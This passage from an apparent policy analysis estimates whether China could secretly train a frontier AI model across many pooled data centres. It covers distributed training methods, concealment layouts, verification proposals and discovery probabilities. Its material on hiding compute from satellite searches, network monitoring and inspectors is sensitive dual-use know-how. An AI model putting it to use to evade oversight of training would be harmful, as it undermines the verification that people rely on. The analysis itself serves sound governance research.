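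The example run needs far less capacity. One pair of fibres can carry 64 channels of 800 gigabits per second, or 51 terabits per second in total. At that speed, the sites could exchange the gradient of a trillion-parameter model in a third of a second, about 3% of a 10-second step. China's state carriers could set aside one pair in cables they have already laid. A model with many more inactive parameters would need several pairs.

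Companies already train this way on a smaller scale. Google split the training of Gemini 2.5 across several nearby data center buildings. Nvidia trained a 340-billion-parameter model in two data centers 1,000 km apart at more than 96% of normal speed, according to Aigazine. Neither company had to synchronize dozens of distant sites.

Epoch AI expects companies to prefer single large campuses for as long as they can get the power. Every long link between sites adds a point of failure, and engineers have to coordinate saved copies of the model and restarts across the whole network. A government that wants to hide a run has an additional reason to accept these problems.

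### Exchanging updates less often

*Low-communication training* lets each site work alone for a while between exchanges. The best-known method is DiLoCo, which researchers at Google DeepMind introduced in 2023. It repeats four steps:

1. Every site starts with the same copy of the model.
2. Each site trains its copy on its own share of the data for a fixed number of steps, without contacting the others.
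3. Each site subtracts its new parameters from the old ones, and the sites average these differences.
4. An *outer optimiser*, a rule for turning the average difference into an update, changes the shared model. Every site then starts again from the result.

Suppose one parameter starts at 0.50 and two sites train it to 0.44 and 0.48. The average decrease is 0.04, so plain averaging would set the parameter to 0.46. DiLoCo's outer optimiser also has momentum, so it adds part of the changes from earlier rounds. If those rounds had also lowered the parameter, the new value might be 0.45.

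The original DiLoCo experiments used up to 500 local steps with only a small loss of performance, according to Epoch AI's *How far can decentralized training over the internet scale?* (2025). But the sites still sent the whole model at once and waited for it to arrive. *Streaming DiLoCo with overlapping communication* (2025) divides the model into pieces, sends them at different times while the chips keep computing, and shortens each number sent to 4 bits. Epoch AI estimates that the combined methods use about 100 times less bandwidth than ordinary training. The tests used small models, from 35 million to 1 billion parameters, with two or four copies.

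#### Sites that don't wait for each other

In both methods the slowest site still holds up the rest. *Decoupled DiLoCo for Resilient Distributed Pre-training* (Douillard, Rush and colleagues, 2026) describes a method that removes this constraint. Each group of chips sends pieces of its model to a central computer, which merges whatever has arrived within a short window and sends back the result. The computer gives more weight to groups that have processed more data. A group that breaks down misses some rounds and catches up later.

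*Decoupled DiLoCo* (Douillard, 2026) describes training a 12-billion-parameter model on eight groups of chips in four regions of the United States, connected by links of 2 to 5 gigabits per second. Training ran at about the same speed as with all eight groups in one data center, while ordinary training over the same links was 10 to 20 times slower. The comparison with ordinary training favors the new method, as the paper acknowledges, because a serious project would arrange faster links in advance.

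In a simulation with a 5-billion-parameter model at eight sites, ordinary training needed 198 gigabits per second to keep the chips busy 95% of the time, while the new method needed 0.84 gigabits per second with 4-bit numbers. At a trillion parameters and 10-second steps, the new method would need about 17 gigabits per second. This is more than the 3.2 calculated above because these sites exchange each piece of the model every 24 steps instead of every 500.

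Splitting the chips into independent groups also reduces the time lost to broken hardware. The paper simulates 600,000 chips that each fail about once a year. They did useful work 69% of the time as one group and 94% of the time as eight. The real gain would probably be smaller, because Meta's Llama 3 run was interrupted only once per 5.8 chip-years. At that rate, the example run's 500,000 chips would fail about as often as 86,000 simulated ones. Even 150,000 simulated chips in a single group did useful work 88% of the time. An open run could also divide its chips into groups inside one building, so this gain doesn't offset the cost of hiding.

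The method helps with the mixture of chips that Beijing would get from commercial owners. The researchers combined two generations of Google's TPU chips, and the slowest groups ran 18% behind the fastest. The cluster did useful work 84% of the time when every group had to wait for the others and 100% of the time when none had to wait, and the models scored about the same. Each site in a pooled run could therefore use one kind of chip, but Huawei and Nvidia chips differ much more than two TPU generations do.

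Borrowed chips could also join part-time. In another experiment, the researchers doubled the number of groups for half of the training work, to imitate chips that are free at night. The run took 25% less time, the most the extra chips could save in theory.

#### What the model loses

Model copies trained separately at different sites drift apart, so their averaged update is less useful than one from synchronized chips. The run needs more computing to produce an equally good model, even if no chip is ever idle. *Communication-Efficient Language Model Training Scales Reliably and Robustly* (2025) found that DiLoCo with two or more copies usually gave slightly worse results than ordinary training, but two copies did slightly better when the model had more than several billion parameters. The paper's formulas predicted this exception, and its runs with 4 and 10 billion parameters confirmed it.

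From the same study, Epoch AI calculated that going from one site to eight is like losing a third of the computing, because the run needs 1.5 times as much for the same result. It extended the trend to 10,000 sites, which would need about six times as much. These two figures fit a simple rule:

extra computing factor ≈ (number of sites)^0.195

The rule gives factors of 1.4 for five sites, 1.8 for 20 and 2.4 for 95. It is a long extrapolation from small models.

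Google's newer results look better, but benchmark scores are a coarse measure. Gemma models trained with Decoupled DiLoCo averaged 64.1% on a set of benchmarks, against 64.4% for ordinary training. When Douillard, Rush and colleagues gave a 2-billion-parameter model 50% more computing, its error on unseen data fell by only 0.8%, and its average score on text tasks hardly changed. Training across eight sites could therefore waste a third of the computing without much effect on the benchmarks.

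More sites also make the averaging harder. The updates from different groups point in almost unrelated directions, so their plain average is much shorter than any one of them, only a quarter as long with 16 groups. The researchers correct for this by averaging the lengths and directions separately. Even so, a small model trained by 16 groups averaged 33.6% on image tasks, against 37.6% with eight. The researchers think larger models and more data would narrow the gap. In their longest test, which used 50 times as much data, eight groups did slightly better than ordinary training.

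Poorly tuned settings are another source of loss. The best learning rate, which controls how much the model changes at each step, can vary with the number of sites or the time between exchanges. *DistP* (Jovanović, Iacob and colleagues, 2026) gives rules for tuning a small model and carrying the settings over to a larger one. In the largest test, on a model with 823 million parameters, the rules lowered the model's error by 8.1% compared with older settings. But they don't fully cover an outer optimiser with momentum, the kind DiLoCo uses. If a pooled run of a much larger model gained or lost sites halfway through, its engineers might have to find new settings while half a million chips were running.

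#### Training over the ordinary internet

*Covenant-72B* (Lidin, Sarfi and colleagues, 2026) describes training a 72-billion-parameter model on about 1.1 trillion tokens, using computers that participants connected over the internet in return for payment. Up to 20 participants contributed to each round, usually with eight Nvidia B200 chips each. They trained for 20 minutes, then spent an average of 70 seconds exchanging updates, so the chips were computing about 94.5% of the time. The figure was 82% for INTELLECT-1, an earlier 10-billion-parameter model trained over the internet.

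Each participant sent only the largest 1.6% of its changes, each shortened to 2 bits, and saved the rest for later rounds. For a trillion-parameter model with the same 30 steps between exchanges, a site would have to upload only about 0.7 gigabits per second. But in Covenant's design every participant downloads everyone else's changes, so with 95 sites, each would have to download about 70 gigabits per second unless a central computer merged the changes first.

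The finished model scored 67.1% on MMLU, a broad test of knowledge, but scored lower than Meta's Llama 2 70B on several other tests. Llama 2 70B scored 65.6% on MMLU and was trained on nearly twice as much text. Llama 2 dates from 2023, and the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of the training method because the two models were trained on different data.

| Run | Parameters | Groups of chips | Speed |
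|---|---|---|---|
| Nvidia's two-site test | 340 billion | 2 | Over 96% of single-site speed |
| Decoupled DiLoCo | 12 billion | 8 | About single-site speed |
| Covenant-72B | 72 billion | Up to 20 | Computing 94.5% of the time |
| INTELLECT-1 | 10 billion | Up to 14 | Computing 82% of the time |

Training Covenant-72B took about 5 × 10^23 operations, so the example run would be roughly 2,000 times larger. Epoch AI thinks frontier-scale training over the internet is technically feasible but doubts that volunteer networks can gather enough chips this decade. That obstacle matters much less to a state that can take chips from their owners and connect them with its own fibre.

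### Reinforcement learning needs less traffic

Developers now spend much of their computing on *reinforcement learning*, in which the model writes many answers to a problem, a program scores them, and training makes the better answers more likely. Writing the answers takes most of the computing. A site that only writes answers needs a recent copy of the model and sends back text and scores instead of gradients.

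The machines that write answers can use a slightly outdated copy of the model. Developers often let that copy fall two to five updates behind the training, so the chips can keep working while new copies are sent. INTELLECT-2, a project that trained a 32-billion-parameter model, used more than 800 machines, and the ones writing answers used four times as much computing as the ones updating the model.

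Sending out a fresh copy of a trillion-parameter model once an hour takes about 4.4 gigabits per second. The text sent back takes far less, about 32 megabits per second even at a million tokens a second and four bytes per token.

If half of the example run's computing went to reinforcement learning, in the same proportions as INTELLECT-2, 100,000 chips would exchange gradients during that half and the other 400,000 would generate answers. Spreading the run across sites would then reduce efficiency mainly in the half spent on ordinary training. A layout that was only 70% efficient for ordinary training might be about 80% efficient overall.

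Reinforcement learning would also be easier to disguise. The chips that generate answers are doing inference, so their power use doesn't swing as it does in training, and an operator could truthfully say that the chips run a finished model. Generating answers also suits Nvidia's H20, which would contribute little to ordinary training.

### China's long-distance network

In December 2025, China opened an experimental fibre network that could make multi-site training easier. The Future Network Test Facility, also called CENI, joins 40 cities with 55,000 km of fibre. According to Gizmodo, its director, Liu Yunjie, told the state-run Science and Technology Daily that the connected computing centres reach 98% of the efficiency of a single centre. He named training large AI models as one use.

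The most detailed claim about training reached English readers through Introl's *China's 1,243-Mile AI Supercomputer*, a company blog post that relays the South China Morning Post. Liu said a model with hundreds of billions of parameters typically needs more than 500,000 steps, each taking about 16 seconds on the new network and more than 20 seconds longer without it. At 16 seconds each, 500,000 steps take 93 days, almost exactly the length of the example run.

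Introl doesn't name a model or give the number of chips or sites. Liu may have been describing a typical job rather than one his team had finished. The network reaches 40 cities, but that doesn't show that 40 computing centers ever trained one model together. An efficiency of 98% is believable for two or three sites, since Nvidia reported more than 96%, but it is weak evidence for a run across dozens.

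In the best-documented test, which involved no training, the network carried 72 terabytes from a radio telescope in Guizhou to a university in Hubei in 1.6 hours, according to the Chinese Academy of Engineering (2025). That is 100 gigabits per second, easily enough for low-communication training of a trillion-parameter model. Exchanging that model's gradients between sites at every 10-second step would take 16 times as much. Even Liu's 16-second steps, with 300 billion parameters, would need at least 300 gigabits per second for an exchange at every step.

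Introl also repeats a claim that the same transfer would take 699 days on the regular internet. This implies a connection of about 10 megabits per second, slower than many home lines. Chinese data centers already have much faster connections, so the comparison is a poor measure of what the new network adds for them.

The network's steadiness may be more useful than its speed. A synchronised run has to wait for the last message, so one lost packet can delay every site. Liu said that in earlier tests the network lost no packets over 13,000 km and that delays varied by less than 20 microseconds even under full load (All About Industries' *Super-fast computer network China tests CENI, its new data highway*). The demonstration involved steering a vehicle in a factory 500 km away. Tom's Hardware also describes a research network whose early demonstrations centred on moving data. China therefore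 has the links for a multi-site run, but these reports don't show that it has done one at scale.

### Three layouts for the example run

Beijing could divide the example run's 0.94 GW among five sites of about 190 MW, 20 sites of just under 48 MW or 95 sites of about 10 MW.

| | 5 sites | 20 sites | 95 sites |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chips per site | 100,000 | 25,000 | 5,300 |
| Fibre route | 2,500 km | 4,000 km | 9,500 km |
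| Cost if the fibre is new | $0.15 billion | $0.24 billion | $0.57 billion |
| Spare chips | 2,800 | 3,700 | 6,100 |
| Staff on site | 600 | 1,000 | 2,900 |
| Efficiency under Epoch AI's trend | 73% | 56% | 41% |
| Likely efficiency | 95% | 85% | 70% |
| Length of the run | 95 days | 106 days | 129 days |

The fibre estimates are based on a ring with sites 500, 200 and 100 km apart, at the American prices Epoch AI uses. New long routes would also need amplifiers, but the carriers could avoid most of the cost by using existing cables. Even at full price, fibre for 95 sites would add only 2% to the $30 billion cost of a training run that wasn't hidden.

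The table's figures for spare chips are based on Meta's interruption rate and the assumption that half of all interruptions put an eight-chip server out of action for two days. On average, about 240 servers would be out at once across the whole run. Each site needs enough spares for days when unusually many of its servers are out, and small sites can't share spares quickly, so 95 sites need about twice as many in total as five sites. The spares still amount to a few thousand chips, which is a minor expense.

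Staff numbers rise faster. The table includes 500 people for work that depends on the number of chips, plus 25 for each site, which is enough to fill five posts around the clock. Commercial sites would already employ many of these people, but they would still see the new work. Each site also has a landlord, a power supplier, a telecom carrier and local officials. If ten outsiders per site had to know something about the arrangement, they would add 50 people in the first layout and 950 in the last.

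#### Efficiency and the choice of links

Efficiency is the most uncertain part of the table. If sites had very fast links and exchanged data at every step, all three layouts could in principle reach about 95%. Five large campuses could have such links without attracting attention, because big data centers need a lot of capacity anyway. But the carrier's engineers would know that 32 terabits per second, a sixth of the capacity of a transatlantic cable, is unusual for a 10 MW building.

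If all 95 small sites had ordinary business links, they would have to exchange updates rarely, and their efficiency would be 41% on Epoch AI's trend. A better design would use fast links to join neighbouring sites into about eight regional groups, which would exchange updates with each other less often. The same trend gives 67% for eight groups, though Google's results suggest the trend may underestimate efficiency. The 70% in the table is a guess based on a design like this, and the 85% for 20 sites assumes a mixture of fast and slow links.

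Beijing could add chips instead of accepting a longer run. To finish in 90 days, it would need about 26,000 more chips with five sites (costing $1.6 billion at Horinger's prices), 88,000 with 20 sites ($5.3 billion) and 214,000 with 95 sites ($13 billion).

Extra chips are hard to add to the 95-site layout because each site is already at its 10 MW limit. Another 214,000 chips would need about 40 more sites, which would lower efficiency again and require still more chips. If Epoch AI's trend is right and all the sites work separately, the total would level off at about 290 sites and 1.5 million chips, far more 910Cs than Huawei had sold by March 2026.

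#### What each layout hides

Each of the five large sites would have about as much computing power as Huawei's Horinger campus. Beijing would have to use existing campuses or build new ones in plain view, and in either case it would be hiding what the chips were doing.

Sites of 48 MW are also large enough to identify from above, so dividing the run among 20 of them doesn't hide the buildings, but the state has many more places to choose from and an observer has less reason to examine any one site closely. In the 95-site layout, the buildings could escape notice because each site is close to the roughly 10 MW at which satellite searches start to fail. But having so many sites gives observers more chances to find at least one.

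The network links can also reveal the sites. A carrier employee could notice steady traffic between one building and seven others in provinces where the supposed customer has no business, a pattern that satellite images would not show. If the sites train in step, their power draw may also rise and fall together unless the operators smooth it. Low-communication training reduces both traces because the sites exchange less data and don't run in step.

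Losing a site does less damage when there are many. A raid, a fire or a newspaper story that closed one of five sites would remove a fifth of the chips, but losing one of 95 would hardly matter if the others didn't have to wait for it. More sites also make theft easier, because every site has to hold a full copy of the model. A spy who got into the least secure of the 95 could steal the whole model as it stood that day.

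### How investigators would catch such a network

*Distributed and Decentralised Training* (2025) explains why multi-site methods worry people who work on AI regulation. Large training runs have been easy to detect because they needed one big data center, which few organisations could build. Scher and Thiergart suggest in *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* that inspectors may have to monitor even fairly small data centers, because several with perhaps 5,000 chips each could carry out a large run together. Each site in the 95-site layout would be about that size.

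The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), an American non-profit that works on the dangers of advanced AI, has proposed an agreement, led by the United States and China, to halt the development of superhuman AI. Owners would have to register any cluster with more computing power than 16 H100s. MIRI's *Catching illicit distributed training operations during an AI pause* (2026) examines a loophole in this rule. A government could keep thousands of clusters just under the limit, train one model on all of them, and deny everything if someone found a cluster.

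MIRI reviewed the research on distributed training and built a simulator to estimate how well such a network would work at sizes nobody has tried. It then added a second limit to the proposal, so owners would also have to register any cluster with more than 1,280 gigabytes of fast chip memory, the amount in 16 H100s. MIRI estimates that this limit would nearly double the cost of a secret frontier run and require five times as many clusters.

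MIRI concludes that such a network would be very unlikely to stay secret. When the agreement began, governments would locate and track most existing AI chips, leaving few for a secret project. Technicians would have to visit tens of thousands of clusters to install and maintain them, and the agreement would protect and reward anyone who reported what they saw. The United States and China could also inspect sites at random or on suspicion, and records or network traffic at one site might lead inspectors to the rest.

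That conclusion depends on an agreement that doesn't exist. Without one, nobody registers chips or inspects Chinese data centers, and a Chinese technician who talks to a foreign government risks prison instead of earning a reward. MIRI's network is also much more scattered than a pooled run would have to be. The example run would need about 24,000 clusters of 16 H100e each, even before any loss of efficiency. With no 16-chip limit to avoid, Beijing could use between five and 95 sites, and a few thousand people could run them.

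Scher and Thiergart discuss a rule that would limit communication between chips instead. Inspectors would let chips communicate freely within small groups of, for example, 128, but restrict each group's connection to everything else, so that it could send answers to users but not exchange gradients with other groups. Low-communication training makes the limit harder to set, because the less data the sites need to exchange, the lower the limit has to be. Inspectors would also need to be inside the building to check the cables.

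MIRI's most useful idea for a foreign government today is that one site can lead to the others. All the sites need the same software, regular contact with whatever merges their updates, and engineers who can diagnose a fault anywhere in the network. A spy or hacker who reached those engineers could reveal all 95 locations at once, however well each building was hidden.

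## Estimating the chance of discovery

Nobody has ever caught a state hiding a frontier training run, so analysts can't calculate the chance of discovering a pooled run from past cases. The nearest substitute is the history of other large programmes that governments tried to keep secret. That history gives a rough rate of discovery, which analysts have to adjust for the number of sites, the length of the run and the secret programmes that nobody has found.

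### How other secret programmes came to light

| Programme | Work began | Came to light | Progress by then | What exposed it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Soviet biological weapons | 1973 | 1989 | Weapons developed | A defector |
| Enrichment plant at Natanz, Iran | About 2000 | August 2002 | Under construction | An exile group, then satellite images |
| Reactor at Al Kibar, Syria | About 2001 | March 2007 | Nearly finished | Stolen photographs |
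| Enrichment plant at Fordow, Iran | About 2006 | September 2009 | Under construction | Western intelligence |
| Missile silos near Yumen, China | Early 2020 | June 2021 | Under construction | Commercial satellite images |
| Lithography project in Shenzhen, China | About 2019 | December 2025 | Working prototype | People who talked to Reuters |

The Soviet Union signed a treaty banning biological weapons in 1972. The following year it set up Biopreparat, a supposedly civilian pharmaceutical organisation that grew to employ tens of thousands of people. In April 1979 anthrax escaped from a military plant in Sverdlovsk and killed at least 66 people. American officials soon suspected a weapons accident, but Soviet officials blamed contaminated meat, and some respected Western scientists found that plausible. Proof came only in 1989, when Vladimir Pasechnik, who ran one of Biopreparat's institutes,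 defected to Britain.

A large workforce doesn't guarantee an early leak. Biopreparat avoided one with far more staff than a pooled run would need. But its scientists lived in a closed country and could rarely meet foreigners, while Chinese AI engineers use the internet, change employers and have former classmates in California.

An Iranian exile group made Natanz public at a press conference in Washington, but thought it was a plant for making reactor fuel. Analysts at the Institute for Science and International Security, a think tank, then found the site in satellite images and identified it as a probable uranium enrichment plant. The building had been secret for about two years, but Iran had started its enrichment work in the mid-1980s, so the project had stayed hidden several times longer than its most conspicuous site.

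Iran dug its Fordow enrichment plant into a mountain near Qom, with room for about 3,000 centrifuges. In September 2009, Iran suddenly told the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), which inspects nuclear sites, that it was building a second enrichment plant. Four days later, the American, French and British leaders revealed the site publicly. American officials said they had been watching it for years. Throughout that time, someone relying on newspapers would have believed that Iran had only one enrichment plant.

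Syria disguised its reactor more carefully. Its builders put a false roof and outer walls around the reactor to change its shape, buried the cooling pipes that ran to the Euphrates, and left the site without a security fence or visible air defences. American analysts had noticed the building in satellite images by 2005 but couldn't tell what it was for. In March 2007 Israeli intelligence obtained photographs taken inside it, reportedly from the computer of a Syrian official visiting Vienna, and Israel bombed the building that September. The reactor, which had never operated, was designed to produce about 25 MW of heat. The example run would give off nearly 40 times as much.

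Researchers at the Middlebury Institute found the missile silos near Yumen in commercial satellite images. China had covered each construction site with an inflatable dome, as it had done earlier at a missile training area, and had laid out about 120 of them in a regular grid in the desert. Within two months, other analysts had found two more silo fields. The domes hid the work from satellites, but once analysts knew the pattern, they could find other domes more easily. Building 95 small data centers to a standard design would likewise risk making the rest easier to find once analysts had identified one.

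The Shenzhen project resembles a pooled run more closely than any other case in the table, because it involves the same government and Huawei has a leading role. It aims to build a machine that uses extreme ultraviolet light to print the finest circuits on chips. Only the Dutch company ASML can now supply such machines. Reuters reported that a team including former ASML engineers had finished a prototype in early 2025, and that some recruits worked under false names. The prototype produced the right kind of light but had not yet made working chips. Outsiders had long known that China wanted such a machine, but they learned how far the project had got only after people with knowledge of it talked, about six years after it began and most of a year after the team finished the prototype.

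Satellite images alone exposed only one of the six programmes, the silos, which stood in open desert. The other discoveries depended wholly or partly on informants, spies or stolen documents. Spies inside the Manhattan Project also leaked its secrets. *Nuclear espionage and AI governance* describes how they gave the Soviet Union the design of the plutonium bomb and methods of enriching uranium. American counterintelligence was weak partly because several agencies shared the job, and partly because the project needed talent too badly to be selective in hiring. A pooled run would also have to recruit from a small group of experts, and could not turn many away.

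Training is in some ways easier to hide than weapons work. According to *Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research* (2026), AI research appears harder to detect than past weapons programmes because its only inputs with a notable physical footprint are data centers and chips, and it needs relatively few chips. A pooled training run loses part of that advantage because it needs half a million chips, but unlike uranium enrichment, it leaves no residue. IAEA inspectors learned a great deal about Iran's enrichment from uranium particles on the equipment, years after the work. A model with a trillion parameters takes up about 2 terabytes, so engineers could carry it out on one disk and return the chips to their owners.

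### The secrets that nobody has found

The table contains only programmes that somebody exposed, so it makes discovery look more certain than it is. *I'm Sorry Dave* (2025) describes the same problem with spies inside an organisation. The best spies may never be caught, so organisations tend to underestimate how many they have.

Some programmes are known only because the governments that ran them revealed them. China declassified the 816 plant, and South Africa announced in 1993 that it had built six nuclear bombs and taken them apart. If either government had kept quiet, outsiders might still be unsure what had happened.

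A simple calculation shows how much the missing cases matter. The six programmes in the table were secret for about 34 years in total before they came to light:

6 discoveries ÷ 34 years ≈ 0.175 discoveries per year of secrecy

The six exposed programmes stayed hidden for a combined 34 years. If the rate of discovery is constant, a secret programme has about a 16% chance of exposure in any one year. This estimate leaves out programmes that are still hidden, and nobody knows how many there are. If there were one for each exposed programme, and each had already stayed hidden for ten years, the total would rise to 94 years with the same six discoveries, and the yearly chance would fall to about 6%.

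Researchers can sometimes correct for cases they haven't seen by comparing two separate estimates. Epoch AI could compare its estimate of smuggled chips with a calculation based on sellers inside China. There is no similar second estimate for secret state programmes.

Another bias works in the opposite direction, because foreign governments often know about a programme before the public does. They knew about Fordow before it was made public, and the US military said it already knew about China's missile build-up when the public discovered it. A rate based on public dates therefore understates how quickly an intelligence service can discover a programme.

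The record of nuclear inspections is similarly mixed. *Nuclear Arms Control Verification* (2023) reports that the strongest systems, including those for the American-Russian missile treaties, have had no known major failures. The IAEA's older safeguards, which focused on sites that governments had declared, repeatedly missed undeclared ones. Each weapons programme at those undeclared sites was discovered or abandoned before it had produced a bomb.

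That last result depended on how long it takes to make a nuclear weapon. A government needs years to build an enrichment plant or a reactor and then make enough material for a weapon, so inspectors could miss a site for a long time and still find it soon enough. A pooled training run in existing buildings might be finished in six months, which would leave inspectors much less time to find it.

### The AI 2040 model of a covert project

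The most detailed published model of a hidden AI programme is in a supplement to *AI 2040*, a scenario the AI Futures Project released in July 2026. The group calls the scenario a recommendation, not a prediction. In it, the United States and China agree to slow AI development, which delays superintelligence, AI far more capable than any human, from 2030 to 2040. The supplement models how much computing power China could keep outside the agreement.

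Under the agreement Astral Codex Ten describes, the two governments take joint control of the supply of new chips, locate all the existing ones, and move nearly all of them into data centers that the other side's auditors can inspect. The auditors also work inside chip factories. The supplement assumes all this access when it estimates that the governments could trace 98.5% of existing chips.

The remaining 1.5% of the world's roughly 70 million H100e is about 1 million, nearly three times the size of the example run. That would be a large pool if it were all in one country. If inspectors instead missed 1.5% of the chips in every country, they would miss only 30,000 to 90,000 of the 2 to 6 million H100e in China. A government that planned to cheat would presumably be harder to audit than the others, so the share missed in China should be higher than the world average.

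The supplement's median for a Chinese diversion effort is 1.5 million H100e. In a discussion below the AI Futures Project's post *Plan A*, a member of the group explains that this figure doesn't yet account for the chance that the other side detects the project. In the scenario's branch with a covert Chinese project, the project has about 500,000 H100e hidden beneath a hydroelectric dam. A dam is a sensible site because it provides power, cooling water and a reason to dig tunnels.

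By the start of 2029 in the scenario, the world has about 200 million H100e, roughly half of which are used for AI research and development. The hidden project has 1/200 as much computing power as that open research. The AI Futures Project estimates that a tenfold cut in computing power slows the fastest phase of AI progress, when AI systems improve their own successors, by a factor of about six, with an 80% range of 3.5 to 8. If each further tenfold cut had the same effect, a 200-fold cut would slow the project by a factor of about 60, with a range of 18 to 120.

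That extrapolation is rough, and it leaves out that the hidden project would get better algorithms from open research, though not more chips. The group proposes that the legal projects improve mainly by adding chips, with strict limits on new algorithms. Astral Codex Ten reports the group's calculation that a project with the missing 1.5% would need more than a decade to gain a decisive advantage.

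The plan therefore depends on keeping the hidden project too small, compared with everyone else's, to catch up before someone finds it, rather than on finding it quickly. The paper considers it very likely that a project of this size would be detected even without new tools, but with less confidence. Its confidence that nothing will remain hidden by 2040 comes mainly from technology that doesn't exist yet, such as reliable lie detectors.

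They also say that many of the team had different intuitions about covert projects and that they are still substantially uncertain. Their open questions include whether governments can stop the theft of model weights (a model's trained parameters) and how much a hidden project could gain from distillation (training one model on another's answers). They think more work could improve the analysis considerably.

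None of the percentages applies directly to a pooled run in 2026, because the agreement they are based on doesn't exist. Friedman reports in *AI 2040 Mistakes Technical Legibility for Political Feasibility* that the individual authors give the plan a 3% to 15% chance of happening. They also put the chance that such a deal would collapse or be seriously impaired within ten years at about 48%. Friedman objects that a scenario can't test a policy if it assumes the political change the policy needs.

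A podcast summary by Rodriguez and Cox, who discuss the plan with one of its authors, gives a similar figure, with about 99% of AI computing power in large data centers that owners could declare. That is the share inspectors could count if every owner cooperated. Without inspections, outsiders have only the incomplete public ledger of chip owners.

### Many sites and many clues

Splitting a run makes each site less noticeable but gives outsiders more sites to find. If there are *n* sites, and each has the same independent chance *p* of discovery, then

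chance of finding at least one = 1 − (1 − p)^n

If there are 95 sites and each has a 2% chance of being discovered, the chance of finding at least one is 1 − 0.98^95, or 85%. If the chance per site is 0.5%, it falls to 38%. Neither per-site figure comes from data. The result depends strongly on the chance per site, which nobody can measure to within a factor of four.

The formula can also be worked backward to find how well Beijing must hide each site to have an even chance that none is found.

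| Layout | Highest chance of discovery per site | Computing power per site |
|---|---|---|
| 5 sites | 12.9% | 76,000 H100e |
| 20 sites | 3.4% | 19,000 H100e |
| 95 sites | 0.7% | 4,000 H100e |

Going from five sites to 95 makes sense only if each small site is about 18 times less likely to be found than each large one. That is plausible for satellite searches, which start to miss sites near 10 MW. It is much less plausible for leaks, because every site has a landlord, guards and technicians, and a technician at a small site is about as likely to talk as one at a large site.

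#### Why the sites are not independent

The formula treats discovery at each site as an independent event. But the sites in a pooled run would share designers, suppliers, software and security rules, so a mistake at one would often be repeated at the others.

Suppose there is a 10% chance that the standard disguise has a flaw, such as an unusual cooling unit that analysts learn to recognise. If it does, each site has a 20% chance of discovery. If it doesn't, outsiders find none. The average chance per site is still 2%, as before, but the chance of finding at least one site is now only about 10%, down from 85%. If the disguise is flawed, however, outsiders find about 19 of the 95 sites.

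Sites that share a design and suppliers may be discovered together, so an analyst who treats each site's chance of discovery as independent will tend to overstate the chance of finding at least one site and understate the chance of finding a large part of the network at once. Beijing could reduce this shared risk by giving each site a different design and different suppliers, but that would involve more companies and make repairs harder.

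#### Finding a site without finding the project

A foreign analyst who discovers one 10 MW building full of Huawei chips can't tell from that alone that it belongs to a secret training effort, because China has many small data centers and most do ordinary work. Similarly, American analysts had satellite images of Syria's reactor for about two years without knowing what the building was for.

If an analyst who finds a site has only a 10% chance of recognising that it belongs to a pooled run, the chance that any given site exposes the project drops from 2% to 0.2%. Across 95 independent sites, this gives a 17% chance of exposing the project, compared with an 85% chance of finding at least one site. The gap would shrink if analysts shared their findings. At 2% per site, there is a 57% chance of finding two or more, and two buildings with the same odd feature in different provinces would be more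 suspicious than one.

Leaks from the centre work differently. If there is a separate 15% chance that a planner or network engineer reveals the whole project, the combined chance rises from 17% to 30%:

1 − (0.83 × 0.85) ≈ 0.30

That one leak risk adds almost as much as all 95 buildings together.

#### Combining kinds of evidence

The same arithmetic applies to different methods of detection. If satellite images, chip records, paperwork and informants each had an independent 20% chance of exposing the run, the chance that at least one succeeded would be 59%. Teague and colleagues similarly conclude, though without numbers, that no single method rules out undersea sites but several together make them much harder to hide.

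Baker and colleagues describe their six approaches to checking AI agreements as largely independent. That is reasonable for a security feature inside a chip and a power sensor outside it. Whistleblowing, staff interviews and intelligence work are less independent because they all depend on people with inside knowledge, so a state that keeps its staff loyal and frightened weakens all three. Baker and colleagues treat satellite images and open-source information as less robust supplements, but these are among the few methods available to outsiders when there is no agreement.

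Methods can also help each other, which the 59% doesn't account for. A rumour that a project exists gives analysts a reason to look again at old images, and a strange building gives spies a reason to approach the people who work there. In Syria, the images showed where the building was and the photographs showed what was in it, and neither would have been as useful alone. Koopmanschap and Barten decline to estimate the smallest site a government could find, because that depends on what intelligence agencies achieve by combining all their methods, and there is little public information about that.

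### What silence proves

By December 2026 nobody had reported public evidence of a pooled run. The more likely it is that a run would have produced such evidence by then, the more reassuring its absence is.

Suppose an analyst starts with a 5% estimate that a run is under way, and that outsiders have an 80% chance of detecting a real one. Out of 1,000 situations like this, 50 would include a run. Outsiders would detect 40 of these and miss ten. The other 950 would contain nothing to find. If the analyst hears nothing, the chance of a hidden run is

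10 ÷ (10 + 950) ≈ 1%

If outsiders have only a 20% chance of detecting a real run, they miss 40 of the 50. The estimate after hearing nothing is then 40 ÷ 990, or about 4%, so months of silence have barely changed it.

| Starting estimate | Chance of detecting a real run | Estimate after finding nothing |
|---|---|---|
| 5% | 80% | 1% |
| 5% | 20% | 4% |
| 30% | 80% | 8% |
| 30% | 20% | 26% |

The starting estimate of the chance that a hidden effort exists matters at least as much as the quality of the search. The 5% is an illustration, but a low number is reasonable while Chinese policy favours spreading AI through the economy. If that policy changed, an analyst should raise the estimate even if nobody had found a hidden site.

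Hearing nothing is weaker evidence against a secret run for the public than for a well-informed government, which may not disclose what it detects. The United States didn't publish its evidence on Syria's reactor until April 2008, seven months after Israel bombed it. If outsiders have an 80% chance of detecting a run but only half of all detections become public, the public has a 40% chance of hearing about it. Hearing nothing would then lower the probability of a secret run from 5% to about 3%.

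A lack of evidence fits a secret programme run by a competent government, but it fits the absence of a programme at least as well, so it can't raise the estimated chance that one exists above 5%. Finding nothing would leave the estimate at 5% if concealment were perfect, and would lower it otherwise.

The same calculation applies to alarms. Suppose a suspicious campus would turn up in 80% of cases with a run and 20% of cases without one. Of the 1,000 situations, 40 would produce a true alarm and 190 a false one. An analyst who sees such a campus should raise the estimate from 5% to about 17%, which justifies a closer look but little more. If only 5% of cases without a run produced a false alarm, the same evidence would raise the estimate to 46%. Work on telling ordinary data centers from suspicious ones may therefore help as much as better cameras.

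### Ninety days or two years

The longer a secret has to last, the more likely it is to be discovered. The table below uses the discovery rate from the six exposed programmes, and the lower rate from adding six that stayed hidden for ten years each. A site that takes two years to build and is then used for training for 90 days has to stay secret for about 27 months.

| Time that the secret must last | Six exposed programmes | With six hidden ones added |
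|---|---|---|
| 90 days of training alone | 4% | 2% |
| 6 months, including moving the chips | 8% | 3% |
| 27 months, including construction | 33% | 13% |

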